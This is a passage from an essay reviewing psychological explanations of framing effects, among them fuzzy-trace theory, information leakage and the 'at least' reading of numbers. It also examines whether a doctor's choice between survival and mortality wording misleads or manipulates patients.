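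In *Explaining Risky Choices with Judgments* (2021), Reyna, Brainerd and colleagues found that people rated a chance of losing nothing as substantially better than a chance of gaining nothing. "Losing" is the less pleasant word, so its associations should have made that option seem worse. Prospect theory doesn't predict the difference either, because both outcomes are zero and should add nothing to an option's value. The result makes sense if people respond to the meaning of the whole phrase, since losing nothing is good news and gaining nothing is bad news.

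### Fuzzy-trace theory

Reyna and Brainerd (1991), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, proposed that people prefer to reason with the gist of information rather than its exact details. They take in the numbers too, but adults tend to rely on the simplest gist that still distinguishes the options. The simplest gist of a quantity is whether there is some or none.

In the gain frame, "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". The two summaries differ only in the possibility that no one is saved, which is worse than saving some, so people choose the sure programme. In the loss frame, the sure programme becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". The difference is now the possibility that no one dies, which favours the gamble.

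On this theory, the frame changes the mental summary a person uses to choose. They may remember the figures and even know that the two versions match, but they decide on the basis of "some" and "none". According to *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, zero has such influence because it differs from every other number in kind, marking the absence of something rather than its presence, whereas 200 and 400 differ only in amount.

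The theory could also explain the lung cancer results. The mortality wording compares 10 immediate deaths under surgery with none under radiation, and this contrast between some and none should favour radiation. The survival wording lacks that contrast because its figures are 90 and 100.

### Deleting the zero

Researchers have tested fuzzy-trace theory against prospect theory by deleting parts of the gamble. In the disease problem, they can delete the outcome in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. The gamble then offers a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved in one frame, and a two-thirds probability that 600 will die in the other. The deleted outcome has no value in prospect theory, so the gamble's scores stay at 94 and −353 and the framing effect should remain. In fuzzy-trace theory the effect should disappear, because both options now reduce to "some saved" in the first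 frame and "some die" in the second.

Deleting the non-zero part of the gamble has the opposite effect on the gist, leaving only the contrast between some and none. The gamble then offers a two-thirds probability that no one will be saved in the gain frame, or a one-third probability that no one will die in the loss frame. Both theories predict a large framing effect in this case.

Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from the United States and Germany, using four problems about the environment and health. Zhou and colleagues repeated it with 1,119 people in China. DeKay's 2026 replication included the same comparisons among its American participants. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the gamble, first under the gain frame and then under the loss frame.

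| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner | Zhou and colleagues | DeKay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30 / 61 | 44 / 65 | 24 / 48 |
| Zero part deleted | 52 / 48 | 57 / 54 | 37 / 30 |
| Non-zero part deleted | 23 / 78 | 31 / 76 | 11 / 82 |

In all three studies, the usual effect disappeared without the zero part and grew much larger without the non-zero part. This is strong evidence against the claim that prospect theory's curves produce the effect. *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals* (Reyna, 2023) concludes that such results count against the value and weighting functions, but not against the reference point, which fuzzy-trace theory also needs. A person has to see the outcomes as gains or losses before "none" can be bad news in one frame and good news in the other.

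A defender of prospect theory could reply that shortening the description of a gamble changes the gamble. Readers who are told only that there is a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved have to guess what happens otherwise, and they may suppose that some people would still be saved. DeKay notes that prospect theory doesn't specify what people infer from incomplete descriptions. The reply therefore protects the theory but leaves it with no prediction about these versions of the problem.

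Zhou and colleagues also varied how many children the gamble would save on average. Under the standard gain wording, 44% of participants chose the gamble when it would save about 20% fewer children than the sure option, and 50% chose it when it would save about 20% more. If participants had been calculating these averages, their choices should have shifted more. The small shift is easier to explain if they relied on the gist of the options, which stayed the same throughout.

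### Rivals to the gist explanation

The explicated valence account, proposed by Tombu and Mandel, is another possible explanation for the deletion experiments besides gist. It holds that choices depend on whether an option's description mentions good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. DeKay and Dou scored these descriptions +1, −1 and 0 respectively, and predicted that the gamble would become more popular as its score rose relative to the sure option's.

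In the standard gain frame, the sure programme is described only in terms of survivors and scores +1, while the gamble is described with both outcomes and scores 0, so people should prefer the sure programme. In the loss frame, the sure programme scores −1 and the gamble looks better. Deleting the zero part of the gamble gives both options the same score, and deleting the non-zero part doubles the difference between them. Fuzzy-trace theory makes the same predictions, but here the change is in a more general impression of good or bad.

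Fuzzy-trace theory predicts no framing effect when the descriptions are complete. If the sure programme mentions both the 200 people saved and the 400 not saved, "some saved" compares well with "none saved", but "some not saved" compares badly with the chance that everyone lives. These contrasts cancel out in both frames. The simple valence scores also predict no effect, because every complete description scores 0. Contrary to both predictions, DeKay found an effect with complete descriptions, though it was less than half the usual size (25% chose the gamble in the gain frame and 35% in the loss frame).

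DeKay could account for it by adjusting the valence scores. If "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", a complete description of the sure programme comes out slightly positive in the gain frame and, by the same reasoning, slightly negative in the loss frame. The adjusted model fitted the choices better than any gist model DeKay tested. DeKay had not preregistered this version, which is a reason for caution, but it also did better than its valence and gist rivals on the earlier data from DeKay and Dou. This suggests that people's impressions come in degrees and are not limited to "some" and "none".

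Fuzzy-trace theory has better support from how framing effects develop with age. In *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* (1994), Reyna and Ellis gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. They found that the younger children attended to differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while the older children showed one. One would expect this if reliance on gist grows with age. Reyna points out that if prospect theory's curves explained this pattern, adults would have to perceive quantities less accurately than children do.

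Different people may also reach the same choice in different ways. Huizenga and colleagues wrote formal versions of the main theories and compared how well they fitted the choices of children, adolescents and adults. The best fit for most individuals was a hybrid that combined the gist of the options with the probability of a gain. Reyna objects that the hybrid's prediction of framing effects comes from fuzzy-trace theory, and that the hybrid doesn't itself explain the role of probability. Even so, if people mix strategies, a framing effect in a group of patients doesn't show which mental state the doctor's wording changed in any one patient.

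## Explanations from what the choice of wording tells the listener

Some psychologists deny that "90 survive" and "10 die" give the patient the same information. Craig McKenzie, Jonathan Nelson and Shlomi Sher argue that the patient learns something from the fact that the doctor chose to talk about survivors, because speakers do not choose between such sentences at random. David Mandel argues that many listeners take a bare number to mean "at least" that number, so the two sentences mean different things to them. Both proposals bear on the third premise of the argument against the doctor, because a patient who responds to a real difference in information may not be in a faulty mental state.

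### Why equivalent sentences can carry different information

Information leakage is what a listener can infer from a speaker's choice of one equivalent wording over another. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, accept that people who learn equivalent facts should reach the same conclusions, since anything that follows from one fact also follows from the other. But they think this argument misdescribes the experiments, because researchers can't give people a fact without putting it into words. The patient believes that 90 of 100 survive because the doctor said so, and "the doctor said that 90 survive" is not equivalent to "the doctor said that 10 die". These are different events, and they can support different conclusions.

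The condition for leakage is a matter of probability. Let C be some state of the world that matters to the choice, such as the operation having better results than the usual treatment. Let A be the event that the speaker uses a particular frame. The frame leaks information about C if speakers are more likely to use it when C is true than when C is false, or the reverse:

- P(A | C) ≠ P(A | not C)

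Bayes' theorem then gives the probability a listener should assign to C after hearing the frame:

- P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose a patient initially thinks it equally likely that the operation is better than usual or not, so P(C) is 0.5. Suppose also that doctors use the survival wording 70% of the time when the operation is better than usual and 40% of the time when it isn't. They use the mortality wording otherwise. The patient should reason as follows:

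- After the survival wording: 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64
- After the mortality wording: 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

Two patients who both know that 90 of 100 survive can therefore differ by 30 percentage points in how likely they think the operation is to be better than usual, without either making a mistake. The mortality wording shifts belief slightly more than the survival wording because doctors in this example use it less often. If doctors used the survival wording equally often whether or not the operation was better, hearing it would leave the patient's estimate at 0.5.

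Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent when a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from which frame the speaker chose. They propose that a rational person must respond the same way to information-equivalent frames, but not necessarily to frames that are only logically equivalent. The linguist Bart Geurts makes a related but less persuasive proposal. He argues that the two descriptions of the sure programme differ in meaning, since a person can sensibly be glad that 200 will be saved but not that 400 will die. McKenzie and colleagues reply that it is unclear why such a difference should justify a different choice unless the listener also learns something different.

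The calculation shows what an ideal listener would infer from speakers with known habits. It applies to real patients only if real speakers have such habits and listeners respond to them.

### How speakers choose a frame

McKenzie and Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to describe a thing by whichever share is above its reference point (the earlier, usual or expected level). They asked people to describe a four-ounce measuring cup with water at the two-ounce line. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had been full and "half full" if it had been empty. In a medical version, people were more likely to give a treatment's mortality rate when that rate was above the reference level.

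In experiments published in 2006, Sher and McKenzie tested this idea without telling participants what to expect. Each participant rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had a die with the colours reversed. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the results often differed from what the colours suggested. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants with only one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those with five. A listener who thought the two dice equally likely, and heard "black three out of six times", could be about 70% confident that the die had only one black side.

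Speakers' attitudes also affect their choice of frame. Duchon and colleagues had found that people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had not. Sher and McKenzie later described a team to participants as either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate in both cases, and asked them to report on it to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to report successes if the team was brilliant. Participants in the earlier study may therefore have had some reason to favour the team with "30 successful projects", since people tend to describe good teams that way.

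Speakers can have this habit without being aware of it. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, repeated the glass experiment with 200 people in Japan. When the glass had been empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had been full. This difference was about as large as the smallest one McKenzie and Nelson had found. Among participants who chose as predicted, 47% gave the change in water level as their reason. In a second experiment, 150 people first estimated the amount of water in a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, then described a different picture of a glass at the halfway mark. The earlier picture had a similar influence, with 52% choosing "half full" after the nearly empty glass and 33% after the nearly full one, but none of those who chose as predicted mentioned it.

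The Japanese participants preferred "half empty" in most conditions, whereas McKenzie and colleagues say that people usually describe containers by how full they are. How much a listener can infer from the choice of wording depends on such local habits. Listeners learn more from a phrase that people rarely use, so a patient can infer less from "90 survive" in a hospital where nearly everyone quotes survival rates.

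### What listeners infer

McKenzie and Nelson found that listeners use a speaker's choice of wording to infer what came before. Participants were more likely to think a glass had previously been full if they read that someone had called it "half empty" rather than "half full". In a medical scenario, participants were more likely to infer that the old treatment had saved fewer patients if they were told that the new one had a 50% survival rate rather than a 50% mortality rate. The number was the same in both versions, so its size can't explain the difference.

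People asked directly about a glass might guess what the researcher wants to hear. To avoid this, Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup and an empty cup, asked them to pour half the water from one into the other, and then asked for "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to hand over the originally full cup when asked for a half-empty one. The same happened with quarters and three-quarters, and follow-up questions showed that participants had not realised what the experiment was about.

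These experiments show that frames lead people to make inferences, but not that the inferences cause framing effects. Leong, McKenzie, Sher and Müller-Trede tested the second claim in 2017 with a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. As McKenzie and colleagues describe it, the first experiment had three groups:

- One group read one of the two frames and rated the player's value to a team. They rated him higher if they read "made".
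- Another group read one of the frames and estimated how a typical player performs. They tended to assume that typical players make fewer shots if they read "made".
- A third group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, together with an estimate of typical performance from someone in the second group. They rated him higher if that estimate came from someone who had read "made".

The third group never saw a one-sided description of the player, yet their ratings differed in much the same way as the first group's. Beliefs about what is typical are therefore enough to produce the effect. But the effect may not usually arise this way, because the researchers asked the second group for an estimate, and the first group may never have thought about typical players.

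The second experiment addressed this gap by comparing people who knew different amounts about basketball. Someone who knows the usual shooting percentage doesn't need to infer it from the word "made". The framing effect was much smaller among people who knew more, although the same people showed an ordinary framing effect for a medical treatment. This fits the leakage explanation well, but it doesn't rule out Levin and Gaeth's explanation that positive words bring positive thoughts to mind. Experts have many other thoughts about basketball, which could dilute the influence of a single word, just as tasting ground beef reduces the influence of its label.

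Differences between people provide another test. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math". The sentence states that the groups are equal, but its implicature, what it suggests without stating, is that boys set the standard. They measured how well each participant detected such implicatures in sentences about two invented peoples. In their first experiment, participants who credited the standard-setting group with more natural ability at mathematics later scored 80% on this measure, against 70% for those who credited the other group. The relationship also held for groups without a mathematical stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming.

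Across the experiments, which had 1,593 participants, people who were better at inferring what a speaker implies were more likely to show the framing effect. This counts against the view that framing effects are simply a failure to think. But listeners can reject an implicature. When a stereotype was involved, the effect was weaker among participants who identified these sentences as an influence on their judgement. A patient might likewise notice that his doctor sounds optimistic and decide to give the optimism little weight.

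Many people think a doctor's wording deserves some weight. McKenzie and colleagues described a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. They showed participants a pie chart to make clear that both descriptions stated the same facts. Just over half said it would be in the patient's best interest to be influenced by which description the doctor chose.

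### When the speaker's choice tells the listener nothing

If framing effects come from what listeners infer about the speaker, they should shrink when listeners know the speaker did not choose the wording. In *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, Leong (2020) told some of 439 students that a colleague had chosen how to phrase the basketball player's record, and others that a computer had picked the phrasing at random. The framing effect was about as strong in both groups.

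Two further experiments used a package of ground beef with a torn label. In one, with 436 students, the tear sometimes left only the lean percentage or only the fat percentage legible, and a friend read out the remaining figure. The friend's wording then revealed little, but participants responded to the frame as usual. In the other, with 381 students, some participants learned that the friend had gone out of their way to state the figure missing from the label. This should have made the choice of wording more revealing, but the framing effect did not grow.

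Leong's explanation is that the inference is quick and largely unconscious, so explicitly knowing how the wording was chosen doesn't affect it. Sher and McKenzie had suggested the analogy of someone who knows that a friend's faint smile comes from a nerve disorder but may still get the impression that she is happy. The analogy is plausible, especially since Honda's participants were often unaware of what had influenced their own wording. But it also weakens the case that framing effects are rational. A person who knows that a computer chose the word "made" at random and is still impressed by it is making an error, even if the habit behind the error usually serves them well. The association explanation predicts the same result without any special assumption, because "made" sounds good no matter who or what selects it.

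Leong's last experiment gave a different result. In it, 146 students played a game with two cups in pairs, one as the speaker and the other as the listener. The speaker saw both cups and described one by how full or how empty it was, and the listener guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other. For 16 rounds, both players earned a point when the listener guessed correctly. For the next 16, the speaker earned a point only when the listener guessed wrongly.

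| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers used "full" when the described cup was the fuller one | 76% | 58% |
| Speakers used "full" when the described cup was the emptier one | 27% | 60% |
| Listeners guessed "fuller" after hearing "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listeners guessed "fuller" after hearing "empty" | 33% | 50% |

When their interests were opposed, speakers stopped giving useful hints and listeners stopped following them. People can therefore stop treating a frame as a signal, at least when they have an obvious opponent and receive feedback after every round. Another 49 pairs played with shared interests, but their listeners had to say how the hidden cup compared with the described one. These pairs were as likely to settle on the usual code as on its reverse, in which "full" meant that the described cup was the emptier one. Part of the original result may therefore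 come from matching the word "full" to the answer "fuller", rather than from ordinary habits of speech.

Leong reports a comparable result from a similar game about default options, which take effect if a person does nothing. In this experiment, by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, people accepted the default 90% of the time when the person who set it shared their interests, but 58% when that person's interests conflicted with theirs. A patient normally assumes his doctor is on his side, so he has little reason to stop treating her wording as a hint.

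### Leakage in risky choices

Most of this evidence concerns attribute framing. The disease problem is harder to explain this way because both programmes appear in the same frame. Even if "saved" signals approval, it applies to the gamble as well as the sure programme. A leakage explanation therefore needs a reason why listeners would take a description of both programmes in terms of lives saved as a recommendation of the sure one.

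Sher and McKenzie offer preliminary evidence. They gave participants complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe the problem to a committee. 81% of those who preferred the sure programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member initially thought the two preferences equally likely, hearing the sure programme described as saving lives should raise the probability that the speaker favoured it from 50% to about 63%.

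But these speakers usually described the gamble by both of its outcomes, whichever programme they preferred, so they did not produce the matched wording that participants read in the standard experiment. In another study, Sher and McKenzie made speakers use the same frame for both programmes and told them which programme to promote. Speakers promoting the sure programme were more likely to choose "saved". This shows that people can anticipate the framing effect when they want to persuade, but the researchers worried that the task was artificial. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues still considered the role of leakage in risky choice not well established.

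### Reading a number as "at least"

Mandel's explanation is that people often use a bare number as a minimum. For example, if a form requires two references, an applicant with three has met the requirement. On this lower-bound reading, "200 people will be saved" means that 200 or more will be saved, and "400 people will die" means that 400 or more will die.

The gamble is not open to such readings, because its probabilities of one-third and two-thirds cover every possibility and each outcome saves everyone or no one. It saves exactly 200 people on average. So in the gain frame the sure programme saves at least as many people as the gamble does on average, and in the loss frame it saves at most as many. Someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible has good reason to choose the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second. The usual reversal would then show that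 people had understood the two frames as different problems, rather than that they had responded inconsistently to the same one.

Mandel tested this idea in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). Most participants took an outcome number given without a qualifier to mean "at least" that number, and the framing effect depended strongly on how they read it. When Mandel made the intended reading explicit, the usual framing effect appeared if the numbers were described as minimums and vanished if they were described as exact.

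With "at least", the two versions describe different outcomes, so switching is sensible and is not evidence of a framing effect in the strict sense. The wording with "exactly" is the real test because it makes the descriptions equivalent again. The effect vanished with that wording, which suggests that ordinary readers had not been treating the numbers as exact.

The lower-bound reading can also explain the experiments that deleted part of the gamble, if people read bare probabilities as minimums too. Without the zero part, the gamble offers "a one-third probability that 600 people will be saved", which a reader might take as at least one-third. Both options then have a minimum but no maximum, so neither is clearly better and the framing effect should vanish. Without the non-zero part, the gamble has at least a two-thirds probability that no one will be saved, which makes it look worse and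 should strengthen the effect. All three studies found this pattern. Fuzzy-trace theory and the valence account also predict it, so those experiments can't show which explanation is right.

### Objections and failed replications

The lower-bound reading is less plausible for some other framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues note that framing also affects choices between gambles for money, where few people would take a sure gain of a stated sum to mean at least that sum. If the same process produces the effect for money and for lives, that process probably isn't a misreading of the number.

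Mandel's results may also reflect a demand effect, in which participants respond to what they think the researcher expects. "Exactly" is an odd word in a forecast of deaths, so it may prompt people to compare the numbers carefully, or to notice that the two versions match and feel they should answer them alike. Either response would increase consistency, even among people who already took the bare numbers as exact. Asking people what a number means has a related problem, since "at least" may not occur to them until the researcher offers it as an answer.

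The framing effect has persisted when researchers directly removed the ambiguity. The psychologists Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson added "exactly" to the disease problem and reported on their blog, *Data Colada*, in 2013 that the effect remained. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, used instructions, detailed examples and repeated quizzes to teach participants to infer the unstated part of an outcome, so that if 200 of 600 people were saved, the other 400 died. Participants who understood this still showed robust framing effects, and the results were similar for students and middle-aged adults. Reyna had a rival theory to defend, but Simmons and Nelson did not, and the two tests used quite different methods.

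Complete descriptions, which mention both the people saved and the people not saved, also test the lower-bound reading without using the word "exactly". If at least 200 of 600 people will be saved and at least 400 will not, then exactly 200 will be saved, because the two minimums add up to 600. The lower-bound reading therefore predicts no framing effect when the description of the sure programme is complete. Kühberger describes an experiment by James Druckman in which the effect disappeared when the sure programme read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Kühberger's own experiments gave the same result with "not saved". In DeKay's larger replication, however, a smaller framing effect remained.

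### How much each explanation can account for

In DeKay's figures, the framing effect was about 24 percentage points under the standard wording and 10 points with complete descriptions, so the lower-bound reading could account for at most about 14 of the 24 points, or somewhat more than half. The true share is probably smaller, because completing the description also balances good and bad outcomes and changes the gist. Given the replications with exact numbers, the lower-bound reading seems to strengthen the framing effect in some readers but not to be its main cause.

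Information leakage has better support, but mainly for attribute framing. Speakers' choices of frame carry information, and listeners draw appropriate conclusions from them, which are enough to change their judgements. No experiment has yet measured how much of the ordinary framing effect comes from this process. The effect persists when a computer picks the words, which suggests that association also contributes. *Rational Choice in Context* (Sher, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) argues that other seemingly incidental features of a choice can convey information, so a patient may draw on more than the doctor's choice between "survive" and "die".

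Both processes could affect the same patient. If he hears that 90 of 100 people survive an unfamiliar operation, he might infer that at least 90 survive and that this is a good result for such an operation. Both conclusions favour consent, so his decision alone would not show which he had drawn. Researchers could tell them apart by changing what else he knows. If they told him the usual survival rate for comparable operations, he would not have to infer it from the doctor's wording, but he could still read "90" as a minimum. He could not read it that way if they told him that exactly 90 survived, but he would still have to guess whether 90 is good.

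## Whether a true frame can give the listener a false belief

The simplest charge against the doctor is that she deceived her patient by using a true sentence to give him a false belief. Two of the explanations for framing effects suggest what that belief might be. He may take "90 survive" to mean that at least 90 survive, or he may wrongly infer her opinion of the operation from her choice of words.

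### Why equivalent frames might seem unable to deceive

In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, the philosopher Samuel Director argues that framing effects, "by definition", cannot be deceptive. Equivalent frames give the same information with a different emphasis, so a doctor who uses one of them withholds nothing about the treatment.

A speaker who uses a true frame might still be hiding the fact that she chose the wording for its effect. Director answers this with the case of a furniture salesman who truthfully tells a customer that 90% of couches of a certain model last over five years, knowing that this will sell more couches than saying that 10% don't. Director thinks that the salesman has no duty to explain his choice of words and that the customer's consent to the purchase is valid. He extends the point to medicine, partly because knowing about framing doesn't remove its effect.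 He thinks that if the knowledge wouldn't change a patient's decision, respect for consent doesn't require the doctor to share it, just as it doesn't require the doctor to tell the patient the room number of the operating theatre.

Director adds that a doctor who steers a patient towards surgery does not trick him if surgery is the right treatment, because the belief he ends up with is true. But a patient can reach a true conclusion through a false belief. If the doctor had falsely told him that 99 of 100 patients survive, she would have deceived him about the survival rate even if surgery was his best option. Director's argument therefore depends on the claim that frames create no false beliefs that lead to the conclusion, which assumes that a listener learns only what follows logically from the speaker's words.

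### What a bare number can suggest

Yeo (2024), in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, rejects that assumption. Director's definition is about sentences, but the ethical question is about a doctor's act of mentioning one part of an outcome and leaving out the other. If patients draw a false conclusion from this act, defining the frames as equivalent doesn't undo it.

Yeo relies on Mandel's finding that many people read a bare number as a minimum (64% of participants in one experiment said they did). A patient who hears "10 die" this way thinks at least 10 die, which is true if exactly 10 do. But he wrongly thinks the evidence allows for 20 or 30 deaths. The survival wording misleads him in the other direction by suggesting that more than 90 may survive.

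Yeo concludes that one-sided framing is presumptively wrong because it violates a duty of proper disclosure. Doctors owe their patients the medically relevant truths, and patients reasonably expect these to include precise survival rates. Survival rates are clearly relevant, though people may dispute whether a doctor should reveal other facts, such as a discovery during transplant screening that a man is not his child's biological father. Bioethicists disagree about whether a patient who feels too little fear has failed to understand his options. Yeo's argument avoids that dispute, because a patient who has the wrong figures in mind lacks understanding on either view.

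The two wordings may not be equally misleading, because a number out of 100 can exceed 10 by more than it can exceed 90. Suppose a patient takes the stated number as a minimum and thinks every whole number from there to 100 equally likely. After "10 die" he would expect 55 deaths, which is 45 too many. After "90 survive" he would expect 95 survivors and therefore 5 deaths, which is 5 too few. More realistically, he might think numbers close to the stated one more likely. If each number seemed half as likely as the one below it, he would expect about 11 deaths after the first wording and about 9 after the second, a difference of only about 2. Yeo notes that researchers still need to find out how people assign these probabilities.

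For this operation, the doctor's preferred wording is probably less misleading than the alternative, though it still errs in favour of consent. For an operation that only 10 of 100 patients survive, the survival wording would be the more misleading one.

Yeo also considers a treatment that is equally likely to bring a mild benefit or a great harm. The doctor has a better excuse here for using a frame that dampens the patient's enthusiasm, but he would then be cautious because he had misjudged the probabilities, when he ought to be cautious because the harm is so bad. Yeo accepts misleading frames only if they prevent great harm or greatly enhance autonomy, work reasonably well, and have no equally effective honest alternative. The last condition is hard to meet because a doctor can usually argue openly for the treatment.

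Yeo answers two other objections besides Director's argument from the definition. One is that the duty is too demanding, because a doctor can't control everything her patients infer. Yeo replies that the doctor needs to prevent only reasonable but misleading inferences, and only when she can do so easily. Here she can add "exactly" or state both numbers. She may treat other frames as harmless until evidence shows that they reliably mislead.

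The other objection is that some researchers failed to replicate Mandel's result, and that his participants may have picked whichever reading made their earlier choices look sensible. Yeo answers that a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a precaution that adds only a word or two. That gives the doctor a good reason to take the precaution, but it is a weak reason to accuse her of misleading a patient if she doesn't. Mandel's participants also read a forecast about an epidemic, whereas a doctor who reports that 90 of 100 past patients survived is giving a count, which people have less reason to hear as a minimum.

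The word "exactly" can itself mislead. If 90 of 100 patients in a study survived, sampling error alone means the underlying survival rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. A patient who takes 90% as a minimum is right that the true rate may be higher but wrong that it can't be lower. Telling him that exactly 90% survive would replace that mistake with false confidence in the estimate. Giving him both numbers from the study is safer.

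### A true sentence as a false signal

The patient may also form a false belief about the speaker. In the earlier example of information leakage, doctors used the survival wording for 70% of the better operations and 40% of the others. Hearing that wording raised the patient's estimate of the probability that the operation was better than usual from 0.5 to 0.64.

Now suppose he hears the same sentence from a seller at a private clinic who always quotes survival rates. The wording now carries no information, so a patient who knew the seller's habit would keep his estimate at 0.5. A trusting patient who assumes the seller talks like an ordinary doctor still raises his estimate to 0.64. The table shows the results for 1,000 operations, half of them better than usual.

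| | Ordinary doctors | The seller |
|---|---|---|
| Better operations described by survival | 350 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Other operations described by survival | 200 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Share of operations described by survival that are better | 64% | 50% |
| Trusting patient's estimate | 64% | 64% |

The patient's estimate of 64% rests on the belief that this speaker would have been less likely to say "survive" if the operation had been worse. That belief is true of the ordinary doctors and false of the seller, although each of them truthfully says that 90 of 100 survive. If the patient hears the sentence from an ordinary doctor, his estimate is justified, and it doesn't become false or unjustified if his operation turns out to be one of the 200 that are no better than usual. An estimate based on the seller's sentence is unjustified even if the operation happens to be better.

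A frame is sincere, in this sense, if the speaker's choice of it depends on the facts in the way the listener assumes. A doctor can choose her words for their effect and still be sincere. If she says "90 survive" only when she favours an operation, a patient who concludes from her wording that she favours it is right and has good grounds. But if she favours it because it relieves pain, and he concludes that its survival rate is unusually good, she has misled him. So the first premise of the argument against the doctor, that she picks the frame for its effect, doesn't settle whether her patient forms a false belief.

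Insincere speakers also make sincere ones less informative. If a patient suspects that half of all speakers always use the survival wording, he should expect to hear it for 85% of better operations and 70% of the others. Hearing it would raise his estimate only to about 0.55. The mortality wording would still lower it to 0.33, because only sincere speakers use it.

Whether a real listener is misled depends on how much he trusts the speaker. In Leong's cup game, for example, listeners learned to ignore hints from opponents. A furniture buyer expects a salesman to praise the stock and may infer little from "90% last over five years", but a patient usually trusts his doctor. This difference weakens Director's comparison between the two cases, because the same undisclosed choice of words could leave the patient, but not the buyer, with a false belief.

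### The frame as an implicit recommendation

A sincere frame can work as advice. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer (2015) considers a patient deciding on heart surgery, who needs to know whether it would improve his chance of survival. Neither "90% survive" nor "10% die" answers that question, but the doctor's choice between them can help. In McKenzie and Nelson's experiments, 80–94% of participants chose the survival wording when fewer patients would survive without the surgery, and a smaller share chose it when more would survive without it. A patient can therefore sensibly take the survival wording as a sign that surgery helps.

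In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy claims more generally that well-designed nudges give people reasons and so do not bypass their reasoning. It is rational to choose something because a reliable person recommended it, even if one would not have chosen it otherwise. Levy applies this to a study in which 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient, but only 29% said they would cancel a scan that another doctor had already ordered. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, whereas Levy thinks the other doctor's decision was evidence that the scan was worthwhile. Levy's view doesn't excuse the seller, however, because a misleading frame, much like a lie, engages the listener's reasoning but wrongs him by giving him a bad reason.

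Hurshman (2025), in *Nudging as informing*, argues that some nudges are defensible because patients depend on their doctors to identify what matters in their situation. If a patient is giving too little thought to his good chance of survival, a doctor may leave him better informed by wording the figure to draw his attention to that chance.

In *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, Simkulet (2018) argues that doctors are sometimes obliged to recommend a treatment. If a patient with rabies hesitates over the vaccine that will save his life, Simkulet says, a doctor who remains neutral has not properly informed him. For the same reason, Simkulet regards appropriate framing as part of disclosure. But Simkulet considers false recommendations to be lies, and says that purposely misleading frames seem to be lies too.

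If the doctor wants to recommend the operation, though, she could do so openly. Her patient could then ask for her reasons or seek a second opinion. When the recommendation consists only of the word "survive", he may not notice it, and he can't easily question advice that his doctor could deny having given.

Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, studied a decision where doctors often prefer to hint at their advice. They asked 167 Japanese adults to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and that her doctor asked whether to attempt resuscitation if her heart stopped. When the doctor said that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, 53% agreed to forgo it. When he said that it might make her suffer more, 79% did. These sentences state different facts, so they are not equivalent frames, but the case shows why hidden advice is hard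 to question. The family hears a relevant fact and can't tell that the doctor chose it to steer them. In a second experiment, with 332 people, the doctor mentioned both facts, and their order made no significant difference.

De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist an influence that isn't transparent to them. But a patient who can resist his doctor's optimism still can't examine the reasons for it unless he knows that she has offered an opinion. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) raises the related worry that people who are nudged can reason well and still serve the nudger's ends by doing so. The trusting patient at the clinic is an example. His inference would be sound if the seller talked like an ordinary doctor, and the seller profits from it because that inference is usually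 a good one.

### Deception or manipulation

A speaker whose frame produces a false belief may still not have deceived anyone. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that to deceive someone is to convince him of a falsehood that one has communicated. A manipulator can also cause false beliefs, but does so by interfering with the person's judgement rather than giving him false information. A company might make its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers would wrongly think the pills more potent than a rival's, but the company would have told them nothing false.

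Cohen thinks framing can manipulate people without deceiving them. Suppose two shops charge 3% more for paying by card. One calls the difference a card surcharge. The other calls it a cash discount, knowing that most people will wrongly infer that its prices are lower. Cohen thinks the second shop doesn't deceive its customers, because both shops give the same accurate information.

That verdict is open to doubt, because Cohen also counts a false implicature as a communicated falsehood if competent listeners would ordinarily draw it. If "discount" ordinarily suggests a price below the usual one, and the cash price is no lower than elsewhere, the second shopkeeper has communicated something false. If customers merely like the sound of the word, Cohen's label is right. Applying the distinction therefore requires knowing how the frame influences customers.

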